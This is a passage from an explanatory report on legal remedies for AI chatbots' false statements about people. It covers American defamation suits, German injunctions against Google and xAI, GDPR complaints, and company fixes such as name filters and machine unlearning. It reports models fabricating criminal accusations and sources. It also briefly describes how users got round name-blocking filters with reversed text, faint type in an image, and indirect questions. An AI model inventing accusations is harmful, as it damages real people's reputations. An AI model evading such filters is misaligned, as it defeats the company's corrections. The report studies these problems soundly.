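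Some traditional signs of actual malice also become unreliable when a machine writes the text. Courts have treated an invented source as evidence that a defendant knew a story was false, and Adams noted that Starbuck's allegation of fabricated sources supports his claim. The inference is sound for human reporters, who know when they have made up a witness. But a model can invent a newspaper article without any employee knowing, so the invention is evidence about the model's reliability, and a jury can infer very little from it about anyone's state of mind. It becomes useful evidence of state of mind after someone complains, because an employee who looks for the article and cannot find it has good reason to doubt the model's statement.

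A court could treat the model's internal state as the company's knowledge, so that no person with a guilty mind would have to be found. Models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but these signals fall well short of a belief that a particular accusation is false. In the misfires that Anthropic studied, the model's internal state matched its confident answer. The signals fit better into a negligence claim. If the company could have measured its model's uncertainty about private people and made it decline to answer more often, a jury could consider whether a careful company would have done so.

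### Speech and the cost of lawsuits

Goldman thinks Walters should never have sued, and certainly should have stopped after admitting he had suffered no harm. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms on the case. A company that wins on every point still pays its lawyers, and disputes about industry standards are especially expensive because each side needs experts. Rich or politically motivated plaintiffs could use such suits to pressure a company whose answers they dislike.

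The cost can affect speech as well as profits, because a company that expects a lawsuit over any critical answer about a person may stop its chatbot from discussing living people. That would also block accurate answers about powerful people. Cason wrote that Walters's theory would prevent a company from operating a model like ChatGPT at all, however careful the company was. Google told the Delaware court that judges should dismiss weak defamation claims early, and cited decisions that protect the press in this way. Adams acknowledged the benefits of early dismissal but found no Delaware authority for a stricter standard in defamation cases.

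Plaintiffs can answer that they need a lawsuit to find out what happened. Marrowby cannot see what a chatbot told her clients in private, and the company has the records. If she had to name every reader before a judge would let her ask for those records, she would lose no matter how many people had read the accusation. Early dismissal makes more sense in a newspaper case, because everybody can read the article.

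The plaintiff's difficulty justifies some access to evidence, though perhaps not a full search of the company's files. A judge could first order the company to search its logs for the statements and report how many other users received them. If only the plaintiff received them, the case would end cheaply, but if thousands did, she could then ask who knew about the error and when. In Starbuck's case, the search would also replace the chatbot's figure of 2,843,917 with a real count.

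## German rulings and European data-protection complaints

American plaintiffs have to prove that the AI company was at least careless. In Germany, a person who only wants to stop a false statement does not have to prove fault, and German courts have ordered xAI and Google to stop particular AI answers on this basis. European data-protection law offers another way to get a false answer corrected, even if only the person it describes has read it.

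### Direct and indirect infringers

German courts can issue an injunction against anyone responsible for violating another person's rights, even if they were not at fault, but damages require fault. A direct infringer causes the violation by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false story, while an indirect infringer willingly contributes to someone else's violation.

Since a 2018 ruling, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has treated search engines as indirect infringers for the pages they list. They have to act only after someone gives them specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that a search engine cannot check the whole web in advance, has no contact with the people who write the pages, and is indispensable to anyone who uses the internet.

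If a German newspaper falsely printed that Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, had stolen from her rowing club, she could get an injunction against the newspaper immediately. Google could keep listing the article until she complained, and even afterwards if establishing that the story was false would take an investigation. Her remedy against a false AI search summary would therefore depend on whether a court treated the summary as a list of other people's statements or as Google's own statement.

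### The Munich judgment

A regional court in Munich took the second view in LG München I (2026), its judgment of May 28 in case 26 O 869/26. The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, searches for the publishing house's online shop plus the German word for "scam" produced two AI Overviews. Google's autocomplete had suggested the added word. Both overviews began with "Yes" and accused the business of dubious practices. They linked it to companies associated with subscription traps, described how the supposed scam worked, and advised readers how to respond.

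The publishers had no connection with those companies. The first source both Overviews cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The model seems to have confused the publishers with the businesses the warning was about.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the search produced different summaries, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm.

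The judges gave two main reasons for treating the Overviews as Google's own statements. The first was that the model had generated an answer in new wording and arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used. The second, to which they gave more weight, was that some of the claims appeared in none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that Google had to answer for the results because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms.

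The second of these reasons applies to fabrications and conflations, where the model adds the falsehood. The first could also make Google liable for a summary that only rewords someone else's falsehood, and the judges seem to have accepted this. Google argued that some of the accusations came from customer reviews, but the judges held that it had adopted them by formulating its own statements from them. Section 230 would give an American company a better chance of a defence in that situation.

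Google also asked for the protection that search engines have. The judges replied that people can use the internet with a list of links, so an AI Overview may be convenient but is not indispensable. They added that Google can check an Overview without contacting the websites' authors, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. A 2013 ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either, because a suggested search is at most a question, while the Overview gave an answer.

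The judges were also concerned that the publishers might otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had not made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, no one would be liable for a false accusation that took some work to disprove.

Google warned at the hearing that such liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many people would complain and what each check would cost.

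The ruling made Google directly liable, as news reports said, and the judges rejected the rule that the falsehood must be obvious. But they said that one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint, a question they did not have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. A later court could therefore follow most of the Munich reasoning and still give Google a chance to correct each error before it faces an injunction.

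### Whether users should check

Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts recognise that some people read only the headlines, so a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The Overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to open every link.

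The Pew browsing study supports them, since people in it hardly ever opened a source cited in an AI Overview. Google could easily add a prominent warning, which would weaken the point about missing hints. But in experiments, general warnings have done little to change what readers believe, and the front-page comparison doesn't depend on whether there is a warning.

The judges classed the claim that the publisher was "known for" dubious practices as an opinion. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the judges banned this one because it rested on the false link to the other companies. They also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm produced the text and it did not express anybody's conviction.

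Google had to prove most of the factual accusations, and customer reviews by unknown people were not enough. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm, and the judges did not consider that claim damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google. The other statement did not appear in either Overview.

### The injunction and the planned appeal

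The injunction forbids Google to repeat the listed accusations in the form they took in the Overviews. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managers. The publishers would receive nothing from the fines, which go to the state, and courts do not award damages in interim proceedings of this kind.

Google argued that there was no risk of repetition because its system no longer produced the texts. The judges disagreed, since Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out the algorithm repeating the accusations. They also refused to limit the ban to Germany, because other EU countries recognise German civil judgments under the Brussels I Regulation. That reasoning does not establish that the injunction binds Google in the United States.

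Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on an appeal appears to have been published. Munich's higher regional court would have the final say, because German procedure does not allow appeals over interim injunctions to reach the Federal Court of Justice. Either side would have to start full proceedings to get a ruling from the Federal Court of Justice.

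### What other German courts have decided

The other German rulings rest on several different laws, and not all of them concern statements about people.

| Court and date | AI output in dispute | Main legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, September 10, 2025 | AI Overview about an operation | Competition law | Surgeons lost |
| Hamburg, September 23, 2025 | Grok's claim about a group's funding | Personality rights | Injunction against xAI |
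| Hamm, May 12, 2026 | A clinic's chatbot on its directors' titles | Unfair-competition law | Clinic lost; not final in June |
| Munich, May 28, 2026 | AI Overviews about two publishers | Companies' personality rights | Injunction against Google |
| Berlin, June 1, 2026 | AI texts listing imitations of perfumes | Trademark law | Perfume company lost |
| Aachen, September 24, 2026 | AI Mode's claims about a doctor | Personality rights | Injunction against Google |

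In Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to Google's AI summary of a surgical procedure. Heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they feared it would draw visitors away from their website, and that they relied on antitrust law and the EU's Digital Markets Act. The court found the summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. It thought a false summary could in principle be an unlawful obstruction by a dominant company, but this did not decide the case. The remark would be of little use to Marrowby, who does not compete with Google for readers.

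The Hamburg case is closer to ordinary defamation. Grok falsely wrote that the campaign group Campact received government money. The exchange was publicly visible on X, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains, so Campact could find and save it. The court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim. It found that it had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association.

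In the Hamm case, described in Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), a chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors, both doctors, held specialist titles they did not have. The false claim flattered the directors but could mislead patients, so a consumer association brought the case. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the higher regional court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct. This reasoning might help Marrowby if her former employer used a chatbot that made false statements about her, though she would have to rely on a different law.

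The Hamm court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June, and no later ruling appears to have been published. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, expects an appeal to bring the general question before the Federal Court of Justice. But the court could decide the case just by holding that a clinic is responsible for advertising on its own website, which would leave open whether Google is responsible for summaries of other people's pages.

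Vetrugno also sees the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings as converging on the same result. LG Berlin II (2026), issued four days after the Munich ruling, complicates that view. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI recommended cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that Google had not itself "used" the trademarks. They thought an ordinary user would see an AI summary as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create its own content. They also held that the content depended on what third parties had published and that Google did not steer it.

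The rulings differ partly because trademark law requires that a company use the mark in its own commercial communication, while the law on false statements about people has no such requirement. Nobody in the Berlin case complained of an invented fact, either. But the two courts also disagree about how readers understand the same product and who controls what it produces. Google can cite the Berlin judges on both points when it appeals.

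The Aachen court has since agreed with the Munich court. The case concerned AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which users can put questions to a chatbot. In August 2026, a colleague told a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital about an answer AI Mode had given to a search for his name and the German word for being released from one's duties. The answer attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and employment disputes to the doctor. He complained the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. It kept to that position after receiving a lawyer's letter in September.

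*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode") (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the court issued its injunction on September 24, which was 27 days after the doctor first learned of the answer. The court relied on the Munich reasoning and on Google's refusal to act after two complaints. This is the German case most like Marrowby's, because a model confused an individual with a real offender.

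The judges argued in the order that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This argument is weak because a chatbot may well agree with an objection just because the user made it, and it might do so even when the objection is false. Comparing the answer with the linked pages, as the Munich judges suggested, is a better test.

### Accuracy, correction and erasure

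The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable living person, including false information. Companies cannot use it to protect their reputations, so the Munich publishers had to rely on German personality rights. For Marrowby, the GDPR offers several rights that do not depend on defamation law.

The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain situations, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. The company normally has a month to respond to a request and can extend this by two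 months in complicated cases. A dissatisfied person can complain free of charge to a data-protection authority, which can order changes and impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

How accurate personal data must be depends on what they are used for. An AI company can argue that its chatbot is meant to produce plausible text and that the company tells users so. A task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, addressed this argument in a 2024 report on ChatGPT. It noted that users are likely to take the output as factually accurate, including information about individuals. It considered warnings useful for transparency but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

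It is often unclear what a correction would involve. If a chatbot attributes Matilda Marrowby's prison sentence to Tilda Marrowby, erasing the record of the sentence would remove accurate data about Matilda to prevent a false statement about Tilda. Tilda needs the system to stop connecting the sentence with her. When a chatbot invents a claim, there may be no inaccurate record anywhere, only a model that produces the claim when someone asks.

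### The Holmen complaint

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely said he had killed two of his children. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have helped a neighbour identify him and made the false claim more believable.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data-protection authority on March 20, 2025. It argued that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle and that a notice about possible mistakes did not excuse the violation. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model to stop producing such results.

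Holmen would struggle to show publication in a defamation case because nobody else is known to have received the chatbot's answer. For someone in his position, the main advantage of data protection law is that its accuracy principle applies to what a company does with a person's data, even if only that person sees the result.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web, and its answers about Holmen no longer included the accusation. Noyb argued that the inaccurate data might still be in the model. A regulator could reasonably treat the change as progress but not as proof of a correction, since a user without web search might still get the old answer.

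The Norwegian authority does not appear to have published a decision. Such cases can be delayed partly because the GDPR generally gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office, which for OpenAI is Ireland. Noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at the American parent company and argued that the Irish office did not make the relevant decisions alone. An earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, began in Austria in April 2024, went to the Irish authority that September, and was still open in March 2025.

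This is much slower than the 27 days in Aachen. The Bavarian authority that contacted Microsoft for the court reporter Martin Bernklau got a faster result, but it did not last. A formal order backed by a fine might have a longer-lasting effect, if an authority ever issued one.

### Whether a model contains personal data

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. If those weights contain personal data, the rights to correction and erasure apply to the model itself. Otherwise, they apply only to its inputs and outputs.

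Hamburg's data-protection authority took the second position in a discussion paper in July 2024. It pointed out that a model breaks text into fragments and stores numerical relationships between them, so the weights contain no record of a person that someone could look up. The GDPR still applies when a model's answer contains personal data. On this view, Marrowby could demand that a company stop its chatbot from calling her a fraudster, but not that it change the weights. The authority also held that a company could lawfully use a model even if its training had violated the GDPR.

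In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that somebody could extract training data about individuals directly from the model, and that users could obtain such data through their questions, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. If a company trained a model unlawfully, authorities can in serious cases order the company to erase it.

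The board has the better argument about storage. A compressed photograph also consists of numbers in which nobody can see a face, but it contains the face because a program can reliably recover it. If a model gives a living celebrity's birthday correctly every time, its weights contain the date in much the same sense.

However, the Hamburg position fits many false statements better. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday probably had no stored date to correct, only a tendency to produce one. The board's test is whether people can obtain data from the training text, and an invented dismissal for drinking was never in that text. A model that attributes someone else's conviction to Tilda every time is an intermediate case, because its weights may hold something that consistently leads to her name.

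For most people the dispute matters less than it seems to, because both positions apply the accuracy principle to the output, which is what an employer or a landlord reads. It matters when the company cannot reliably control the output without changing the model, or when it has released the model's weights. Once the weights are released, anyone can run the model without the company's filters, so a right that covers only the company's own output would not protect Marrowby from the output of other people's copies.

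### Libel and data protection in England

Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards compare defamation and data protection law in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024). They consider libel law a possible but imperfect remedy because it differs between countries and focuses on damages rather than on preventing further falsehoods. They think the data protection rights to correction and erasure may offer more meaningful protection, although researchers are still working out whether companies can comply. The United Kingdom kept these rights after it left the EU, so an English claimant can use either libel or data protection law.

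| | Defamation | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People and companies | Living people |
| Must someone else have received the statement? | Yes | No |
| Threshold | Serious harm to reputation; for a business, serious financial loss | Inaccurate personal data |
| Time limit for going to court | Usually one year | Usually six years |
| Main remedies | Damages, sometimes an injunction | Correction, erasure, and compensation for damage or distress |

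English libel law otherwise favours claimants. The defendant has to prove that a damaging statement is true, and an author or publisher can be liable without having been careless. An AI company might argue that it is neither author nor publisher, which would give it further defences if a court agreed, but the English courts do not appear to have settled the point. Marrowby would find it harder to show that the statement had caused serious harm or was likely to. She would have a case if three clients said they left because of a search summary, but almost none if her only evidence were a screenshot of her own chat.

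With that screenshot, Marrowby could still ask the company for a correction under data-protection law at no cost. The same law has already helped one misquoted writer get an invented quotation removed. If the company ignored her, she could go to court or complain to the Information Commissioner, the British regulator.

She is unlikely to receive much money. In *Aven v. Orbis* (2020), the High Court awarded two businessmen £18,000 each over inaccurate data about them in a dossier on Donald Trump and Russia. The legal costs of such a case can easily exceed the award. A libel claim is probably worth the extra difficulty for someone who has lost a large contract, but someone who mainly wants the chatbot to stop would do better to start with data protection.

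Binns and Edwards also point out the limits of remedies that individuals have to pursue themselves. Marrowby can ask for a correction only if she knows about the error, and she would have to ask every company whose chatbot made it. Binns and Edwards suggest that the law may need to treat false machine-written statements more like pollution, which regulators try to reduce at the source.

### Compared with American law

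Mark Walters lost in Georgia partly because he could not show that OpenAI had been careless, and Robby Starbuck's case in Delaware depends on what Google knew. A German court would not need to decide whether a company was careless or what it knew before ordering it to stop a false statement. Such an injunction places little burden on a company that can block the statement. An American jury can award millions of dollars for an error, which is a good reason to require proof of fault first.

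The courts also treated disclaimers differently, partly because the facts differed. The journalist in Walters's case had specific reasons to distrust the answer, whereas the Munich case involved a confident answer with no visible warning. American and German courts might have agreed on whether the readers in each case were misled.

American courts rarely order a defendant to stop speaking before a trial, because they regard such orders as a threat to free speech. A plaintiff there may therefore wait years for possible damages while a chatbot repeats the statement. The Aachen doctor got his injunction in less than a month, but no money. Wolf River Electric would gain little from an injunction once its customers had gone. To recover its losses in Germany, it would have to bring a separate claim and prove fault after all.

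## What companies change after a complaint

A German court can order Google to stop repeating a false statement, but it generally leaves Google to decide how. Suppose a chatbot tells people that Tilda Marrowby, the imaginary bookkeeper, went to prison for fraud in 2019, when the person imprisoned was Matilda Marrowby. Tilda sends the company a screenshot and the *Eastmere Courier*'s item, which says that the two women are not related. The company could block her name, remove a search summary, try to make the model forget the claim, have the model look her up, train it to say when it doesn't know, or point to its warning that AI makes mistakes.

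### Blocking a name

A name filter is a rule outside the model that blocks any output containing a given name. In November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot could not write "David Mayer". According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a hard-coded filter cut off the output and ended the chat with an error message whenever certain names came up. Users found five more blocked names: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, David Faber, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the Italian data-protection expert Guido Scorza.

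OpenAI unblocked the name David Mayer, saying that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" it. Other names still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, and OpenAI did not explain why. Hood and Turley had objected to false accusations. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI blocked Scorza's name in response to a request to delete his data, but Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block. Mark Walters was suing OpenAI at the time, yet ChatGPT still produced his name when Ars Technica tested it.

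A filter would protect Marrowby as soon as the company switched it on, and rewording a question about her would rarely get round it. 404 Media reported that ChatGPT broke off even when users asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. But the filter would also stop the rowing club from using ChatGPT to write her a letter, and it would block requests about every other Tilda Marrowby. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

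Strangers can also exploit a filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. The filter also did not cover OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. If a recruitment firm used the API to screen applicants, its software could still report that Marrowby had been to prison.

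Meta used a similar block for Robby Starbuck, but it was easier to get round. By April 2025, Meta AI answered written questions about him with "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now." His complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), alleges that when he then asked who was known for changing diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, Meta AI gave his name, and that its next answer linked him to the January 6 riot. The block apparently checked users' questions but not the chatbot's answers. According to Fortune, Starbuck also said that news stories in Meta's products brought up his name and let users ask for more.

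The complaint also argues that a refusal makes people wonder what he did to get his name banned. Prospective clients might well wonder the same about Marrowby, since the chatbot would discuss every other bookkeeper on their list.

A narrower filter would block only answers that connect Tilda with a prison sentence. The chatbot could still discuss her work and other people with her name. But the filter would have to recognise "served time" and "convicted" as versions of the same claim while letting through "Tilda Marrowby has never been to prison". That probably takes a second model, which would make its own mistakes.

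### Removing one search summary

If the claim appears in an AI Overview, Google can stop showing a summary for that search and leave the ordinary links in place, so the public loses little. But people search for the same person in different words, which may be why a false answer about Wolf River Electric still appeared after Google's fix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people look Marrowby up in a year. Sixty type just her name, and the other 40 add words such as "bookkeeper", "Eastmere" or "fraud". If Google removes the summary only for searches of her name alone, up to 40 people can still see the accusation, including those who typed "fraud" because they were suspicious. Google could remove summaries for every search that contains "Marrowby", but people would then lose accurate summaries about Matilda, and clients choosing a solicitor have good reason to look up her conviction.

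### Unlearning the claim

Researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. They usually collect questions and answers about the unwanted fact and adjust the model's weights until those answers become unlikely. Many methods also train on a second set of questions so that the model retains what it should.

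Before a company can make a model unlearn a false claim about someone, it has to find out what the model associates with that person. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on 200 people by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to true facts and false alternatives. Memorisation increased with the size of the model and with the person's presence on the web. A model may therefore have stored nothing about a bookkeeper who appears in one newspaper item, but unlearning needs a specific claim to target, such as a prison sentence that the model attributes to the person every time.

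Unlearning may change how a model retrieves a fact without removing the fact. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) describes this problem as especially marked when the target is a whole person or other entity. Maharjan and Liu (2026) tested for it in *ShadowBench* by trying to make two small models forget Elon Musk, then asking questions that described Musk without naming him. For example, a model might read about the Hyperloop and have to pick out Neuralink as another fact about the same person. They used only questions that the original models had answered correctly.

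Two of the three methods barely changed how closely one model, Qwen3-8B, matched the right answers to direct questions, so the third is the fairest test. It cut the match from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Qwen still answered 65% of the indirect questions correctly and named Musk in its written reasoning 92% of the time. Qwen's accuracy on related people and companies fell from 100% to 76%. The other model, Llama-3-8B, lost more information about Musk, but its accuracy on related people and companies fell to between 37% and 52%, depending on the method.

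With less famous people, the models no longer named the person in their reasoning, but they still answered 60% to 90% of the indirect questions correctly. A model might stop connecting the name Tilda Marrowby with fraud and still tell someone that the treasurer of Eastmere Rowing Club had been to prison.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on private details about 400 invented people and then applied five unlearning methods. With access to the models' inner workings, they recovered much of the information that the unlearning had apparently removed. The same technique recovered nothing beyond chance from a comparison model never trained on those details, which is good evidence that the details had survived the unlearning.

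That finding matters less for a false accusation than for a secret. Somebody who extracts Marrowby's real tax number from a model can misuse it, but a client choosing a bookkeeper is unlikely to take a model apart to find a false claim about her. It may be enough for her that the claim never comes up in ordinary use, which is why the indirect questions about Musk are more worrying.

A model can also infer a removed fact from others that remain. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books: removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may leave the fact that they have the same parents. Wang and colleagues therefore search for chains of facts from which the target fact can be inferred, and rate each chain by the model's confidence in its least certain fact. They give each fact a penalty that rises with the model's confidence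 in it, then remove the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that an Eastmere solicitor called Marrowby went to prison, which is true, and 60% confident that Tilda is that solicitor, which is false. A rule that removes the claim the model is less confident in would remove the false one. But if the model were 95% confident that Tilda was the solicitor, the same rule would remove the true claim about prison. A company would need a person to check which claim is false before removing anything.

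Unlearning does some damage to other knowledge even when its target is well chosen. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the knowledge closest to the target suffered most in every combination of model and method tested. The harshest method made one model almost 13 times worse at predicting text about closely related facts, by a standard measure. With two gentler methods, results on the same measure were 5% to 65% worse. For Tilda, the nearest facts would probably include those about Matilda and the rowing club.

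Unlearning in English may not help Marrowby with a client who asks in another language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning had smaller effects in languages other than the one it was applied in. In a test on a very small Llama model, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found that about half the effect carried over to languages with similar words, but little to Russian or Portuguese.

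Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and they tried to remove facts the models had learned rather than their errors. No company in the known complaints appears to have said that it used unlearning in response.

### Looking her up, declining or adding a warning

Grounding means having the model answer from pages it retrieves. Starbuck's complaint against Meta includes a good example of this working. ChatGPT and Grok both searched the web, found no credible evidence that he had been at the Capitol, and identified Meta AI as the source of the claim. ChatGPT's sources included court records and a public radio database of people charged over the riot. Starbuck had also publicly denied the claim by then, so his denial was available for a search to find.

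Marrowby has only the *Courier*'s item. If the chatbot retrieves it, the sentence saying that the two women are not related should be enough for a correct answer, however the client words the question. If the chatbot finds only a report of Matilda's trial, grounding may produce the false claim instead of preventing it, as probably happened to Ashley MacIsaac. Marrowby could publish a page about herself, which might correct several companies' chatbots at once. It should give her full name, profession and career and leave out the accusation, since a denial could spread it.

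Training the model to say "I don't know" would help people who never find out that a chatbot is accusing them. The only other remedy here that does so is grounding, when good pages exist. Training also doesn't depend on a list of names or searches. But a more cautious model withholds some correct answers, as Kalai and colleagues found, and caution does little to prevent conflations that the model makes with high confidence.

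A general disclaimer does not change the chatbot's answer about Marrowby. According to the complaint, Meta's lawyer nonetheless told Starbuck's lawyer that Meta AI's disclaimer "addresses" the possibility of inaccurate output. Boing Boing's *Conservative activist sues Meta over AI's false claims about him* (2025) quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who accepts that a warning can make a statement sound less like an assertion but says that "a blanket disclaimer doesn't fix everything". The experiments on readers suggest that such disclaimers help very little.

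### When the company replaces the model

Companies replace their models every few months, and a fix to one model may not carry over to the next. Starbuck's case against Meta is the best-documented example of a complaint that continued after the company replaced its model, although most of the details are his allegations, which no court tested.

Starbuck complained to Meta's executives and legal department on August 5, 2024, the day he learned of the false claim. On August 23, Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and considered the matter closed. Meta released a new version of its Llama model in late September. In December, according to Starbuck's lawsuit, Meta AI repeated the claim to one of his relatives and a colleague.

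By the following April, Meta had blocked written answers about him on its website, but it had also launched a voice feature that the block evidently did not cover. The voice feature allegedly repeated the claim, added a guilty plea that never happened, and advised against hiring him. The complaint attributes this to "training data" that still contained the lie, but a model can invent the same false claim twice, so the chatbot could have produced it without any such text.

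The table shows what would probably happen to each remedy if a company fixed the error about Marrowby and later changed models.

| Remedy | After the company replaces the model |
|---|---|
| Name filter | Still works in any product where the company applies it |
| Removed search summary | Still works for the same searches |
| Unlearning | Lost if the company trains a new model on the old data |
| Looking her up | Still works if the new model reads the pages correctly |
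| Training to decline | The company has to repeat the training |
| Disclaimer | Stays, and makes as little difference as before |

Starbuck sued on April 29, 2025. Two days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and said that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem", as Deseret News (2025) reported. By May 2 Meta AI's answers described Starbuck's career accurately. They also mentioned the lawsuit and listed the chatbot's earlier false claims, which could spread the accusations further, as could Google's corrected summaries about MacIsaac.

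Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025. They announced that he would work with the company on reducing political bias and hallucinations, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. Starbuck had asked for $5 million, but Meta would not comment on financial terms or say whether it was paying him for the advice. In their joint statement, they credited Meta with "tremendous strides" in accuracy but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the settlement helped anyone besides Starbuck.

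### The withdrawal of Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained in a letter that Gemma, a family of Google models that anyone can download, had answered a question about her by inventing an accusation of sexual misconduct, with links to news articles that did not exist. On October 31, 2025, a few hours after she published the letter, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*, notes that Google was vague about its reasons.

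The withdrawal stopped people from questioning Gemma on that website, but it couldn't affect copies that developers had already downloaded. Blackburn made this point in a second letter on November 21, writing that developers had already built the model into hundreds of applications (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire*, 2025). If one of those copies confused the two Marrowbys, Tilda would have to find out who was running it and complain to them. Google could correct the next version, but nobody would have to install it.

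According to Blackburn, Google replied that such hallucinations were unavoidable in all language models, and distinguished models for developers from products for consumers. She answered that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, had not invented an accusation when someone asked it the same question. That is fair evidence that Google could have prevented this particular error, but it does not prove her claim that such harm is never inherent in the technology, because Gemini may make a different false claim about someone else. If Gemini's protections depended on web search or on filters outside the model, Google could not simply have moved them into Gemma, since anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

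### Where people can complain

Marrowby could complain to OpenAI without an account. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can use the company's privacy portal to ask it to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. She would have to send proof of identity, her reasons and links to specific chats. OpenAI then weighs her privacy against the public interest, considering factors such as whether she has a public role and how the information affects her. It may refuse, and it does not explain how it removes information when it agrees.

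The demand for links could be a problem, because someone who learns from a client about a false answer has no link to the client's chat. Marrowby would have to get the chatbot to repeat the error to her. OpenAI also "cannot independently investigate disputed facts", and judges accuracy from the evidence people send. The *Courier*'s item should be enough to correct the conflation. If ChatGPT had invented a dismissal for drinking, she might have no document to disprove it unless a former employer was willing to write one.

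Anthropic also accepts complaints about Claude's answers from people who do not use Claude, and asks for details such as screenshots and the prompt. It warns that models do not store text like a database, which limits its ability to find the training data about one person. In its privacy policy, as archived by the website ConductAtlas, the company promises "a reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate output but says this may not always be possible.

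Complaints to other companies have often gone badly, as the Munich publishers found with Google and Martin Bernklau found with Microsoft. Meta's first reply to the letter from Starbuck's lawyer was almost useless. Four days after the letter, an email from a Facebook support address suggested contacting "the party responsible for posting the content", although Meta's own chatbot had produced it.

### Unavoidable errors and costly ones

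The theory of Kalai and colleagues gives Google's position some support, and no method tested so far reliably removes a given claim across all wordings and languages. But a model can decline to answer, and models differ widely in how often they guess. A company therefore has some control over how many false statements its chatbot makes about people, even if no useful chatbot can avoid them entirely.

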